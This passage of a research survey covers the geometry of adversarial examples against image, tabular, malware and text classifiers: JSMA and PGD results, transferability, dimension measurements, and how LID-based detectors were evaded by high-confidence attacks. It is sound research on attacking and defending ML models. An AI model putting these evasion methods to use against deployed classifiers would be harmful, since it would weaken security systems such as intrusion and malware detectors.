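| Classifier | JSMA, before and after | Carlini and Wagner, before and after | Projected gradient descent, before and after |
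|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 53.80 → 1.70 |
| Random forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 38.42 → 0.85 |
| Convolutional network | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 54.38 → 0.16 |

Projected gradient descent looked like the strongest attack before filtering but almost useless afterwards. It changes every feature, so it has many chances to break a rule, and the filter rounds binary fields, which undoes small changes to them. JSMA's sparse changes kept more of their effect on most classifiers, though not on the random forest. The exact figures need some caution because, after filtering, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack have identical scores to two decimal places on both the support vector machine and a decision tree, which would be a strange coincidence for two different sets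 of examples.

A record that passes the filter may still be impossible to produce. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) sorts features into those an attacker controls directly, such as the number of packets sent, those the attacker can influence only by repeating connections, and those that depend on the remote computer. Its attack changes only the directly controlled features and recalculates any totals that depend on them, but the paper does not claim that someone could produce every resulting record by editing real packets. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises several earlier JSMA studies for not making clear how they kept the traffic valid.

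### Records in tables

The same problems arise with other data in tables, such as customer records. A category with three options usually takes up three columns, exactly one of which contains a 1. An attack designed for images may put 0.4 in one of these columns or a 1 in two of them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 19 gradient attacks on tables, 13 of which researchers adapted from image attacks to follow rules of this kind.

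*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) gives a successful attack less weight if the altered record is too far from the original. The threshold distance is twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical ones. With three categorical features and absolute medians that add up to 4, the threshold is 10. A valid record at a distance of 15 exceeds it by 5, so its weight is 1 − 0.9 × 5/10 = 0.55. Impossible records get an extra penalty, but by the published description only if they exceed the threshold. An impossible record close to the original could therefore count in full, unless the tester uses the versions of the attacks that enforce the rules for valid records.

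Sparse changes may also be harder to find in tables. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) reports two attempts to make an attack change fewer features. Undoing the less important changes helped for only one combination of dataset and model, and a penalty on the total change reduced the success rate. This attack is designed to keep records similar to the training data, so the result may not apply to saliency attacks. In the *TabAttackBench* (2025) tests, every attack except projected gradient descent mostly changed numerical features rather than categorical ones.

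### Text and recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes its internal state from each step to the next. This creates a loop, which the original forward derivative can't handle. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this by unfolding the network, which means writing out a separate copy of it for every step. For three steps and a single hidden neuron, the copies are

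h₁ = tanh(a·x₁ + b)

h₂ = tanh(w·h₁ + a·x₂ + b)

h₃ = tanh(w·h₂ + a·x₃ + b)

and the final output is y = v·h₃ + c. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and its slope is 1 − h². There is no loop left, so the chain rule gives the effect of the first item on the final output:

∂y/∂x₁ = v · (1 − h₃²) · w · (1 − h₂²) · w · (1 − h₁²) · a

If v = 2, w = 0.5, a = 1 and each tanh slope is 0.8, the result is 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256.

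Papernot and colleagues tested the method on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each word by 128 numbers, but the attacker can't change these freely because most combinations don't correspond to any word. For each word it replaces, the attack uses the slopes to determine whether each of the 128 numbers should go up or down. It then searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement that best matches these directions.

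The attack changed the network's answer on all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. In one negative review, it replaced "I" with "Excellent" to produce "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A person would still read this as negative, but the sentence is no longer grammatical. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to later work, and they didn't report whether people still read the altered reviews the same way. They also gave no attack results for new reviews, on which the network was 78.21% accurate, compared with 100% on the training reviews.

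Replacing one word can reverse a text's meaning, so a classifier's new label may sometimes be correct. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) addresses this with a black-box search for altered texts that stay close to the original in meaning and grammar. The search succeeded in 97% of attempts against a sentiment classifier and 70% against a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

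## Are adversarial inputs isolated points or connected regions?

Experiments have found large connected adversarial regions around most of the images tested. Researchers had at first suspected that adversarial examples were rare pockets scattered through the input space, a view that *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) attributes to Szegedy and colleagues. An attacker can be imprecise and still succeed when the region is large. Tiny pockets would require very precise control, and a little camera noise would take an input out of them.

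No adversarial example with a clear winning class is isolated in the strict sense, because a network's logits change continuously with the input. For example, if the wrong class leads by 0.5 and the lead can't shrink by more than 10 per unit of L2 distance, the network also misclassifies every input within a distance of 0.05. The open question was how far such regions extend, and in how many directions.

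### Adding noise to adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used random noise to test whether adversarial images are isolated points or form connected regions. They studied two MNIST classifiers, one with a single layer and one convolutional, and OverFeat, an ImageNet photo classifier. They made 125 adversarial images for each network. They then added noise to every adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the new labels. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

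Removing all the wrong labels took noise considerably stronger than the adversarial change, especially on ImageNet, so the adversarial regions were large. They were less stable than the regions around the original images, which kept their labels much more reliably under noise.

These averages hide big differences between images. On ImageNet, nearly every image either kept its label in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all of them. Results on MNIST were more mixed. Weak noise returned more adversarial images to the correct class on the one-layer classifier than on the convolutional network, but under strong noise more of them stayed adversarial.

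Random noise is a weak test of how thin a region is. In a space with 784 dimensions, noise of a given length typically moves an image only about 1/28 of that length along any one fixed direction, including the direction back to the original. For OverFeat, which takes 146,523 features, the fraction is about 1/383. An adversarial image can therefore stay adversarial under a lot of noise even if its region is thin in a few directions. This may also partly explain why the ImageNet examples seemed more stable.

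### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many perpendicular directions lead from an image to an error. Their most successful method uses the gradient g of the loss at the image. To first order, a change r raises the loss by r · g, the sum of the products of their entries. Suppose the network makes a mistake once the loss has risen by γ, and the budget is an L2 length of ε. We can write a change that uses the full budget as r = εu, where u has length 1. The change is large enough if

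ε(u · g) ≥ γ

Dividing both sides by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, gives

(u · g)/‖g‖ ≥ γ/(ε‖g‖) = α

The left side is the cosine of the angle between u and the gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. (The paper prints the formula for α upside down, which would make α greater than 1 whenever the budget is more than large enough.)

The number of perpendicular directions that can all have a cosine of at least α is limited. For k such directions u₁ to uₖ,

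‖g‖² ≥ (u₁ · g)² + … + (uₖ · g)² ≥ kα²‖g‖²

so k is at most 1/α². The first step is Pythagoras' theorem, since the squared components of g along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length. The second step uses the minimum cosine. An attacker can reach the limit, rounded down, if the input has at least that many features. It only takes a rotation of the axes so that k of them make the same angle with the gradient, which gives each a cosine of 1/√k.

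For example, let ε = 5, ‖g‖ = 2 and γ = 2. Then α = 2/(5 × 2) = 0.2, and there are 1/0.04 = 25 directions, each about 78 degrees away from the gradient. A change straight along the gradient would need a length of only 1. The budget is five times that length, and the number of directions is the square of this ratio, so doubling the budget would give 100 directions. The dimension of an adversarial region, counted this way, therefore depends on the budget.

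Because the calculation is approximate, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of γ and counted only the directions that fooled the network. They then tested these directions on a second network. They also picked random points in the space the directions span. On MNIST, all changes had an L2 length of at most 5.

| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second | Random points that fool the first | Random points that fool the second |
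|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images, the fully connected network had more than 200 such directions. The high success rates of random points suggest that the space between these directions is mostly adversarial too. The region is probably adversarial on only one side of the image, because if a change r raises the loss, then to first order −r lowers it. The region should therefore look more like a cone that opens along the gradient than a flat sheet through the image.

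The count also depends on the search method. On fully connected MNIST networks, a search that accounted for the curvature of the loss found 1.00 direction on average. Another search, adapted from Bastani and colleagues, stayed within the area around the image where the network is exactly linear and found 2.58. Unlike the others, this second search guarantees that all the changes it finds lie in one connected region, because its conditions describe a convex set and any weighted average of those changes therefore also fools the network.

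A budget of 5 is large for MNIST. It is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues later made people see a different digit by changing about 26 pixels. The experiment doesn't test whether people still recognise the original digit at every point in the space, so some of the random points may not be adversarial examples.

For Android malware, where features are 0 or 1, Tramèr and colleagues used a variant of JSMA that sorts the features with the highest saliency scores into separate groups of at most ten and flips each group on its own. Because the groups share no features, the changes are perpendicular. The attack found at least one successful group for 89% of the apps and 42 on average, of which 22 also fooled a second network. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than usual. The researchers didn't verify that the altered apps would still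 work.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

If two networks misclassify much of the same region, an adversarial example for one will often fool the other. Tramèr and colleagues examined this by measuring how far apart the decision boundaries of different models are. They moved in a straight line from each test image until the predicted label changed, and compared the distances for two models. They did this in three directions: towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, and a random input with a different label.

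The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. For example, the boundary of a one-layer MNIST classifier was about 4 units from the image in the direction of the nearest image of another class, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 unit of it.

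To fool both models, an attacker only has to go a little past the first model's boundary. With two neural networks, the average distance to the first boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the gap to the second was 0.32. When the second network had adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63. A change of about 2.27 (1.64 + 0.63) would still cross both boundaries on an average image, and this is within the attack's budget of 5. But the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the attack started from a support vector machine.

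Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but a linear model can't compute products, so it had to rely on the rest of the image. The quadratic model learned to use the product, so an attacker could fool it by changing whether the two signs matched. This had no effect on the linear model, and ordinary adversarial examples for the linear model no longer fooled the quadratic one. Both models were still easy to attack, but fooling both required combining the two changes. The example is artificial, and the researchers leave open whether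 any real dataset behaves this way.

### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a network misclassify many different images. This suggests that the adversarial regions around those images extend in a common direction.

Tramèr and colleagues built a simple version without a network. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST, took the difference between the two averages, and shifted every image along it towards the other digit by an L2 length of 4. People could still easily read the digits, though some images had a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

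| Model | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

With all ten digits and an L-infinity budget of 0.3, a similar shift reduced accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. Part of the transfer between models may come from the data, because any accurate model is likely to respond to the difference between the class averages. The convolutional network depended least on this difference and also had far fewer transferable directions in the earlier experiment.

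### Attacks confined to part of the input space

We can also fix the number of dimensions in advance and measure how often an attack succeeds within them. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues did this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), using projected gradient descent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they let the attack change only a random selection of features, or move only along a random set of perpendicular directions.

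On ImageNet, the success rate fell substantially only when the attack could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. With d of n dimensions available and a budget ε in the Lp norm, success depended almost entirely on the single number

ε · (d/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For the L-infinity norm, q is 1, so an attacker who can use a tenth of the dimensions needs ten times the budget for the same success rate. For the L2 norm, q is 2, and the attacker needs √10, or about 3.2, times the budget. The formula works less well for the L1 norm.

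A linear classifier shows where the formula comes from. Suppose its weights are 3, −1, 2 and −2, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. Changing all four features can move the score by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 0.8. Changing two randomly chosen features can move it by 0.4 on average, so the attacker needs twice the budget to get the same effect. Under an L2 budget of ε, the score can move by ε times the L2 length of the weights on the features the attacker may change. The squared length is 18 for all four weights and 9 on average for a random pair, so an attacker limited to two features needs about √2 times the budget. Real networks closely match this model, which supports the linearity explanation of adversarial examples.

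The success rates include inputs the model already misclassified, so on ImageNet they start at roughly 27% with a budget of zero. The formula also applies only to random subspaces, and an attacker would choose a better subspace.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses the network's structure at a given input to calculate a subspace that should contain the adversarial changes. Removing the part of each change that lies in this subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while doing the same with a random subspace of the same dimension only cut it to 25.42%.

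### Local intrinsic dimensionality as a detector

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how other data points are spread around an input, and calculating it doesn't involve an attack. This is a different sense of "dimension" from the one used by Tramèr and colleagues, who count the directions in which an attack succeeds, or by Godfrey and colleagues, who set the number of directions the attacker may use.

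The idea comes from how volume grows. If we double the radius of a disc, its area grows by a factor of 4, or 2². Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³. If the number of data points near an input grows by a factor of 2^m when we double the distance, the data there is roughly m-dimensional. Ma and colleagues estimate this from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

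LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]

The estimated dimension is about 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 12.5 for neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so neighbours at similar distances are a sign of high dimension.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher LID because their neighbours would come from more than one class. They calculated LID at every layer of a network from the distances between an image's neuron outputs and those of its nearest neighbours among 100 ordinary images. A simple classifier then used these values to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones. They evaluated it by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it scores a random adversarial image higher than a random harmless one (50% for guessing).

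The detector scored 99.24% on MNIST and 98.94% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and 92.24% and 95.87% against JSMA. A detector trained only on the single-step gradient method still scored 93.32% against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues tried an attack that lowered the LID while fooling the network, and the full detector detected every attempt.

The detector failed against an easier attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well past the decision boundary. With an L-infinity budget of 0.015, these examples reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images. A summary table in the same paper gives 5% accuracy at about twice the budget, so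 the exact accuracy is uncertain, but the detector offered little protection in either case.

Athalye and colleagues also explain why the earlier attack on the detector failed. As an input moves, its nearest neighbours change, so the gradient of the LID formula points the attack in the wrong direction. The attack could change the input by any amount, so its failure was a sign that the search had got stuck.

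*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) measured how confidence in the wrong class affects detection. On CIFAR-10, an LID-based detector caught 89.17% of Carlini and Wagner's examples when the wrong class only had to have the highest logit. When that logit had to exceed the others by at least 40, the rate fell to 40.38%, even though the detector had been trained on examples with the same lead. High LID may therefore indicate that an input is near a decision boundary. An example just across the boundary has neighbours from both classes, while one deep inside the wrong region may have neighbours as uniform as those of a normal image.

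A more recent detector of this kind, *GradID* (2025), estimates the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients instead of its neurons' outputs. With a ResNet-18, the paper reports detection performance of at least 85.4% against five common attacks on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. LID had also done well against common attacks, so this result doesn't show that the new detector would withstand an attacker who varies the method.

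### Measurements on newer networks

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the regions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They used a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each with and without adversarial training. For each image, they searched for the closest error, then repeatedly for the closest error in a direction perpendicular to those already found, until they had 50 directions. They kept every pixel within its allowed range during each search. Tramèr and colleagues had clipped pixels afterwards, which can leave the directions not exactly perpendicular.

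Paiton and colleagues give accuracies for the first ten directions at several L2 lengths. Converted to the number of images, out of 100, that an attack could push across the boundary, the results are:

| L2 length of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
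| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions in which a change of length 0.5 caused an error. This is much stronger evidence than the MNIST result because the changes are smaller. Even the change in the 50th direction was hardly visible on the ordinary network. The distance needed to cause an error grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the researchers stopped at 50 only because of the computation involved. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the regions could extend in many more directions.

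Paiton and colleagues examined what lay between these directions by following 100 random mixtures of them from each image. The boundary was usually close, but in a few cases it was much farther away. They excluded mixtures that reached the limits of the pixel range before reaching a boundary. In some subspaces, this removed up to 60% of the mixtures for ordinary networks and 40% for adversarially trained ones. The reported distances therefore favour directions where the boundary is near. They show that errors are close in many directions, but not that the whole subspace around an image is adversarial.

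Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the image in these experiments, whereas Tramèr and colleagues found only a small shift in 2017. The two teams used different networks, data and training, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In the newer networks, the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. With ordinary training, the boundary tended to curve away from the image, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial regions are sharp spikes reaching towards the image.

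## How much of the input space does a network assign to each class?

The experiments in the previous section searched near test images. Researchers have also tried to describe all the inputs a network assigns to a class, including unrecognizable ones. Their results show how widely these sets spread and how close they come to random images, but not what share of the input space they fill.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold. For a class c, it is

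PM = {x in [0, 1]^D : p(c|x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of features and p(c|x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c for input x. The set is smaller than the decision region because it leaves out inputs for which c is the most probable class but has a lower probability. For the cat class, it contains the cat photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, along with any static that it classifies as a cat with equally high confidence.

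To collect samples, the researchers start with an image of random pixels. They move it in small steps along the gradient that raises the class's probability, and reset any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1. The search stops as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9, so the samples tend to lie just inside the edge of the set. They repeat the search up to a million times.

### Estimating a dimension from samples

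The participation ratio measures in how many directions a collection of samples varies substantially. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D of the samples' covariance matrix give the variance along D perpendicular directions, and the ratio is

d_PR = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If three eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the result is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three equal eigenvalues give 3, and a single non-zero eigenvalue gives 1.

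The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension uses distances between samples, like the local intrinsic dimensionality that Ma and colleagues used to detect attacks. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that this ratio is at most μ is 1 − μ^(−d), so the median ratio should be 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500.

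The number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension d, so high dimensions would need an impossible number. With too few samples, the estimate is too low. For the networks' sets, the estimate was still rising at a million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

They compared each network's samples with ordinary photographs of the same classes:

| Network | Features | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
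|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not estimated | not estimated |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Neither the WideResNet nor the ResNet-50 was adversarially trained, and both have a robust accuracy of 0%. The ImageNet experiments used a lower confidence threshold of 0.8.

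CLIP converts images and captions into vectors and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between them, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues defined the set for a caption as all images that score at least 0.6 against it. Natural images typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The threshold therefore excludes typical photographs of the thing described, and the samples that pass it look like noise.

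The researchers also used the gibberish caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The dimensions for it were statistically indistinguishable from those for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", so the high dimensions don't depend on the caption meaning anything.

### Eighteen networks with different robustness

Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against attacks that change each feature by at most 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy generally had lower-dimensional samples. The most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250, averaged over classes, and a two-neighbour estimate of about 150. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

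Samples from four of the CIFAR-10 networks show how the change looks:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Noise |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | These two classes are recognisable |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | These three classes are recognisable |

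The relationship is loose. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy is far more robust than an ordinary one, but its figure for frogs is almost as high as the ordinary network's average. Networks with fewer dimensions also don't necessarily vary in the same directions as natural images. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than random directions would.

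### Why a higher dimension could bring a set closer

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link to robustness with a simplified model. They treat the class's set as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions and a random centre in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. In ordinary space, a flat oval disc would be an ellipsoid with d = 2 and D = 3. The expected squared distance from a random image to this set is approximately

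(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the distances from its centre to its edge along each main direction. The 6 appears because a random pixel value has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two such values has a variance of 1/6.

At d = 0 the ellipsoid is a single point, and the formula gives D/6 = 512 for CIFAR-10, which is the expected squared distance between two random images. Each dimension added to the ellipsoid reduces this distance by 1/6, since an image no longer has to move in that direction to reach the ellipsoid. The other term corrects for an ellipsoid that doesn't extend far enough.

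For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the simulation gives a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives only about 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. By either estimate, the set is much closer than a random point.

The set is still too far away for a standard attack to reach. Changing all 3,072 features by 8/255 moves the input by a squared L2 distance of about 3. The model shows how distance can fall as dimension rises, but some other factor must bring the set within an attacker's reach.

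In real networks, the search moved random images by a squared distance of about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. These distances are upper bounds, since a different search might find shorter ones. The search moved photographs of other classes slightly less far.

The distances also show why this measurement isn't a direct test of robustness. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy gets at least 28.93% of test images wrong when an untargeted attack can move each image by a squared distance of only about 3. The search also has a harder goal than such an attack, because it must reach 90% confidence in one particular class.

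### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, a perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, not 3,060 or 250. A network's outputs change continuously, so an image it gives a 95% probability of being a cat is surrounded in every direction by images that also exceed 90%. This is true of any network with at least one such image, however robust it is.

The reported figures measure the spread of samples that started as noise. Independent noise varies equally in all D directions, but chance correlations in a finite sample lower its participation ratio to about D/(1 + D/N), where N is the number of samples. For a million CIFAR-sized noise images, this ratio is about 3,063. The ordinary network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060, so the search had hardly changed the spread of the noise. For a million ImageNet-sized noise images, the ratio is about 130,800, and the ordinary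 ResNet-50's samples had "over 130,000".

A different starting point could give a very different participation ratio for the same set. If the search began with photographs and moved each one only a tiny distance, the samples would still vary mostly as photographs do, so their participation ratio would be much closer to 10 than to 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues report distances for searches that start from photographs, but they don't report dimensions.

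This also means the dimension and the distance aren't independent evidence. When a network's set is close to every random image, the samples remain noise and their participation ratio stays high. When the search has to move far, the gradients can push different starting images further towards common patterns, which lowers the ratio. Part of the correlation between the two may therefore come from the sampling method.

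The comparison with people is also uneven, because a person would confidently recognise a cat in a cartoon, a picture with odd colours or a photograph with visible static over it. Datasets of photographs contain few such images, so their participation ratio of 10 doesn't describe everything people would call a cat. The experiment does clearly show that ordinary networks, unlike people, confidently label many images that look like pure noise.

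The threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually confident inputs on a robust network and typical ones on an ordinary network.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. However, they found only a correlation across 18 networks, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and improve robustness without one causing the other. A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds and then attack them. The researchers also left out networks with gradient masking because sampling would have taken too much computation, and the search failed for one class on each of two networks. No independent team seems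 to have published a replication or a formal reply.

### Cutting through the space at random

In an earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured how many random directions a search needs before it can reach a class. This method doesn't rely on how far samples spread.

In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane normally meet, but two random lines normally miss each other. In general, two flat sets meet when their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the whole space. So if a search reliably reaches a class along d random directions but not along fewer, the class's set has an effective dimension of D − d.

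Fort and colleagues started from a training image of another class and used gradient descent to move it toward the target class along only d random directions. Unlike Godfrey and colleagues' attacks in random subspaces, these searches had no perturbation budget. They repeated the search ten times for each d and recorded the d at which the target class reached a probability of 50%. On a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072 input dimensions, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach that probability.

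This result agrees with the 2026 figure for ordinary networks, and it doesn't come from measuring the spread of noise. For curved sets, however, the effective dimension measures how large the set appears from the starting image, not its dimension in the usual sense. A ball of radius 1 at a distance of 10 has all 3,072 dimensions, but its effective dimension is about 3,072 × (1/10)² ≈ 31. From a closer starting image, the ball appears larger and the number is higher. A high value therefore means that a class is easy to reach in many directions if the attacker can go far enough.

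Fort and colleagues corrupted test images with random noise and in 15 other ways, and found that networks whose classes had higher effective dimensions lost less accuracy. This link with robustness runs in the opposite direction from the one Salvatore and colleagues found. Wider networks and networks trained on more data also had higher-dimensional classes, while training on randomly shuffled labels lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues suggest that more training images may connect separate parts of a class's set into larger ones.

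Both studies can be right, because random corruption isn't an attack and their methods measure different things. But Fort and colleagues chose random noise partly because earlier work had found that it helped predict adversarial robustness. Because the results disagree, it is hard to treat a lower dimension as a general sign of a better network. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers, but the 2026 paper doesn't cite the earlier one.

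Ensembles were an exception in the 2022 results. Averaging the probabilities of several separately trained networks improves accuracy, but here it lowered the effective dimension. For small ensembles, the number of random directions needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, so if one network needs 20, three together need about 60. This makes sense if the networks' confident regions have unrelated shapes, because an input must lie in all of them at once.

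### Close to random images, but almost never hit

Two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9 for the same input, so a network's ten CIFAR-10 sets don't overlap and can fill at most a tenth of image space each on average. Salvatore and colleagues write that an ordinary network's set for one class fills "nearly all of image space", which therefore can't be true of its volume. A high dimension also doesn't imply a large volume. A cube with half the side length of the image cube has all 3,072 dimensions but only 1/2^3072 of the volume, about one part in 10^925.

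A set can even be close to nearly every random image while containing almost none of them. One example is the set of all CIFAR-sized images whose average value is above 0.53. Random noise has an average very close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.0052, because the deviations of its 3,072 values from 0.5 largely cancel out. An average of 0.53 is 5.8 standard deviations higher, so only about four noise images in a billion reach it. But an attacker can move a typical noise image into the set by raising every value by about 0.03, slightly less than the usual limit of 8/255.

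The small changes work because they all push the average in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel. A gradient provides such a direction, so a search can reach a class from random noise in a few small steps even if a million unaltered noise images would contain no member of it. In this example, a dark photograph would need a much larger change than noise to reach the same set. For real networks, Paiton and colleagues' measurements of boundary distances around test images show that photographs can be close to a wrong class too.

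The same example shows that a set has no single size until we decide which inputs to count. Images with an average above 0.53 make up a few billionths of random noise but a substantial share of ordinary photographs. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds this choice into the definition. The theory assigns each input an escape energy φ(x), the smallest permitted change that takes it to the decision boundary. With a budget δ, the vulnerable inputs are

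X_δ = {x in M : φ(x) ≤ δ}

M is a lower-dimensional set that represents realistic data, and a probability distribution on M sets the weight of each part. If 30% of the probability lies on inputs that a change within the budget can move to the boundary, the vulnerable mass is 0.3, even if those inputs have no volume in the full input space. Huang also distinguishes whether such a change exists from whether an attack can find it. The theory clarifies what a measurement should specify but doesn't provide an algorithm for computing the vulnerable mass on a real network.

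### Measuring the amount of boundary

Another approach measures the boundary between classes instead of the regions assigned to them. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates how much decision boundary a network has in a chosen region of the input space. In a 3,072-dimensional space, the boundary has 3,071 dimensions, and its "volume" corresponds to the length of a boundary in two dimensions or its area in three.

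Their method surrounds the boundary with a thin layer of all points within a distance ε of it. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of a thin enough layer as approximately 2ε times the volume of the boundary. Suppose a boundary of length 3 runs through a square with sides of 1. With ε = 0.01, the layer has an area of about 0.06, so about 6% of random points in the square fall inside it. Dividing 0.06 by 2ε, which is 0.02, gives back the length of 3.

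For a network, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points from the region and run the fast gradient sign method on each. If a step of at most ε changes the label, the point counts as part of the layer. The sampling error doesn't depend directly on the number of dimensions, so the method is practical for images. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the result is in principle a lower bound. The layer must also be very thin (ε is between 0.0003 and 0.003 in the main experiments), or the boundary's curvature would affect the result.

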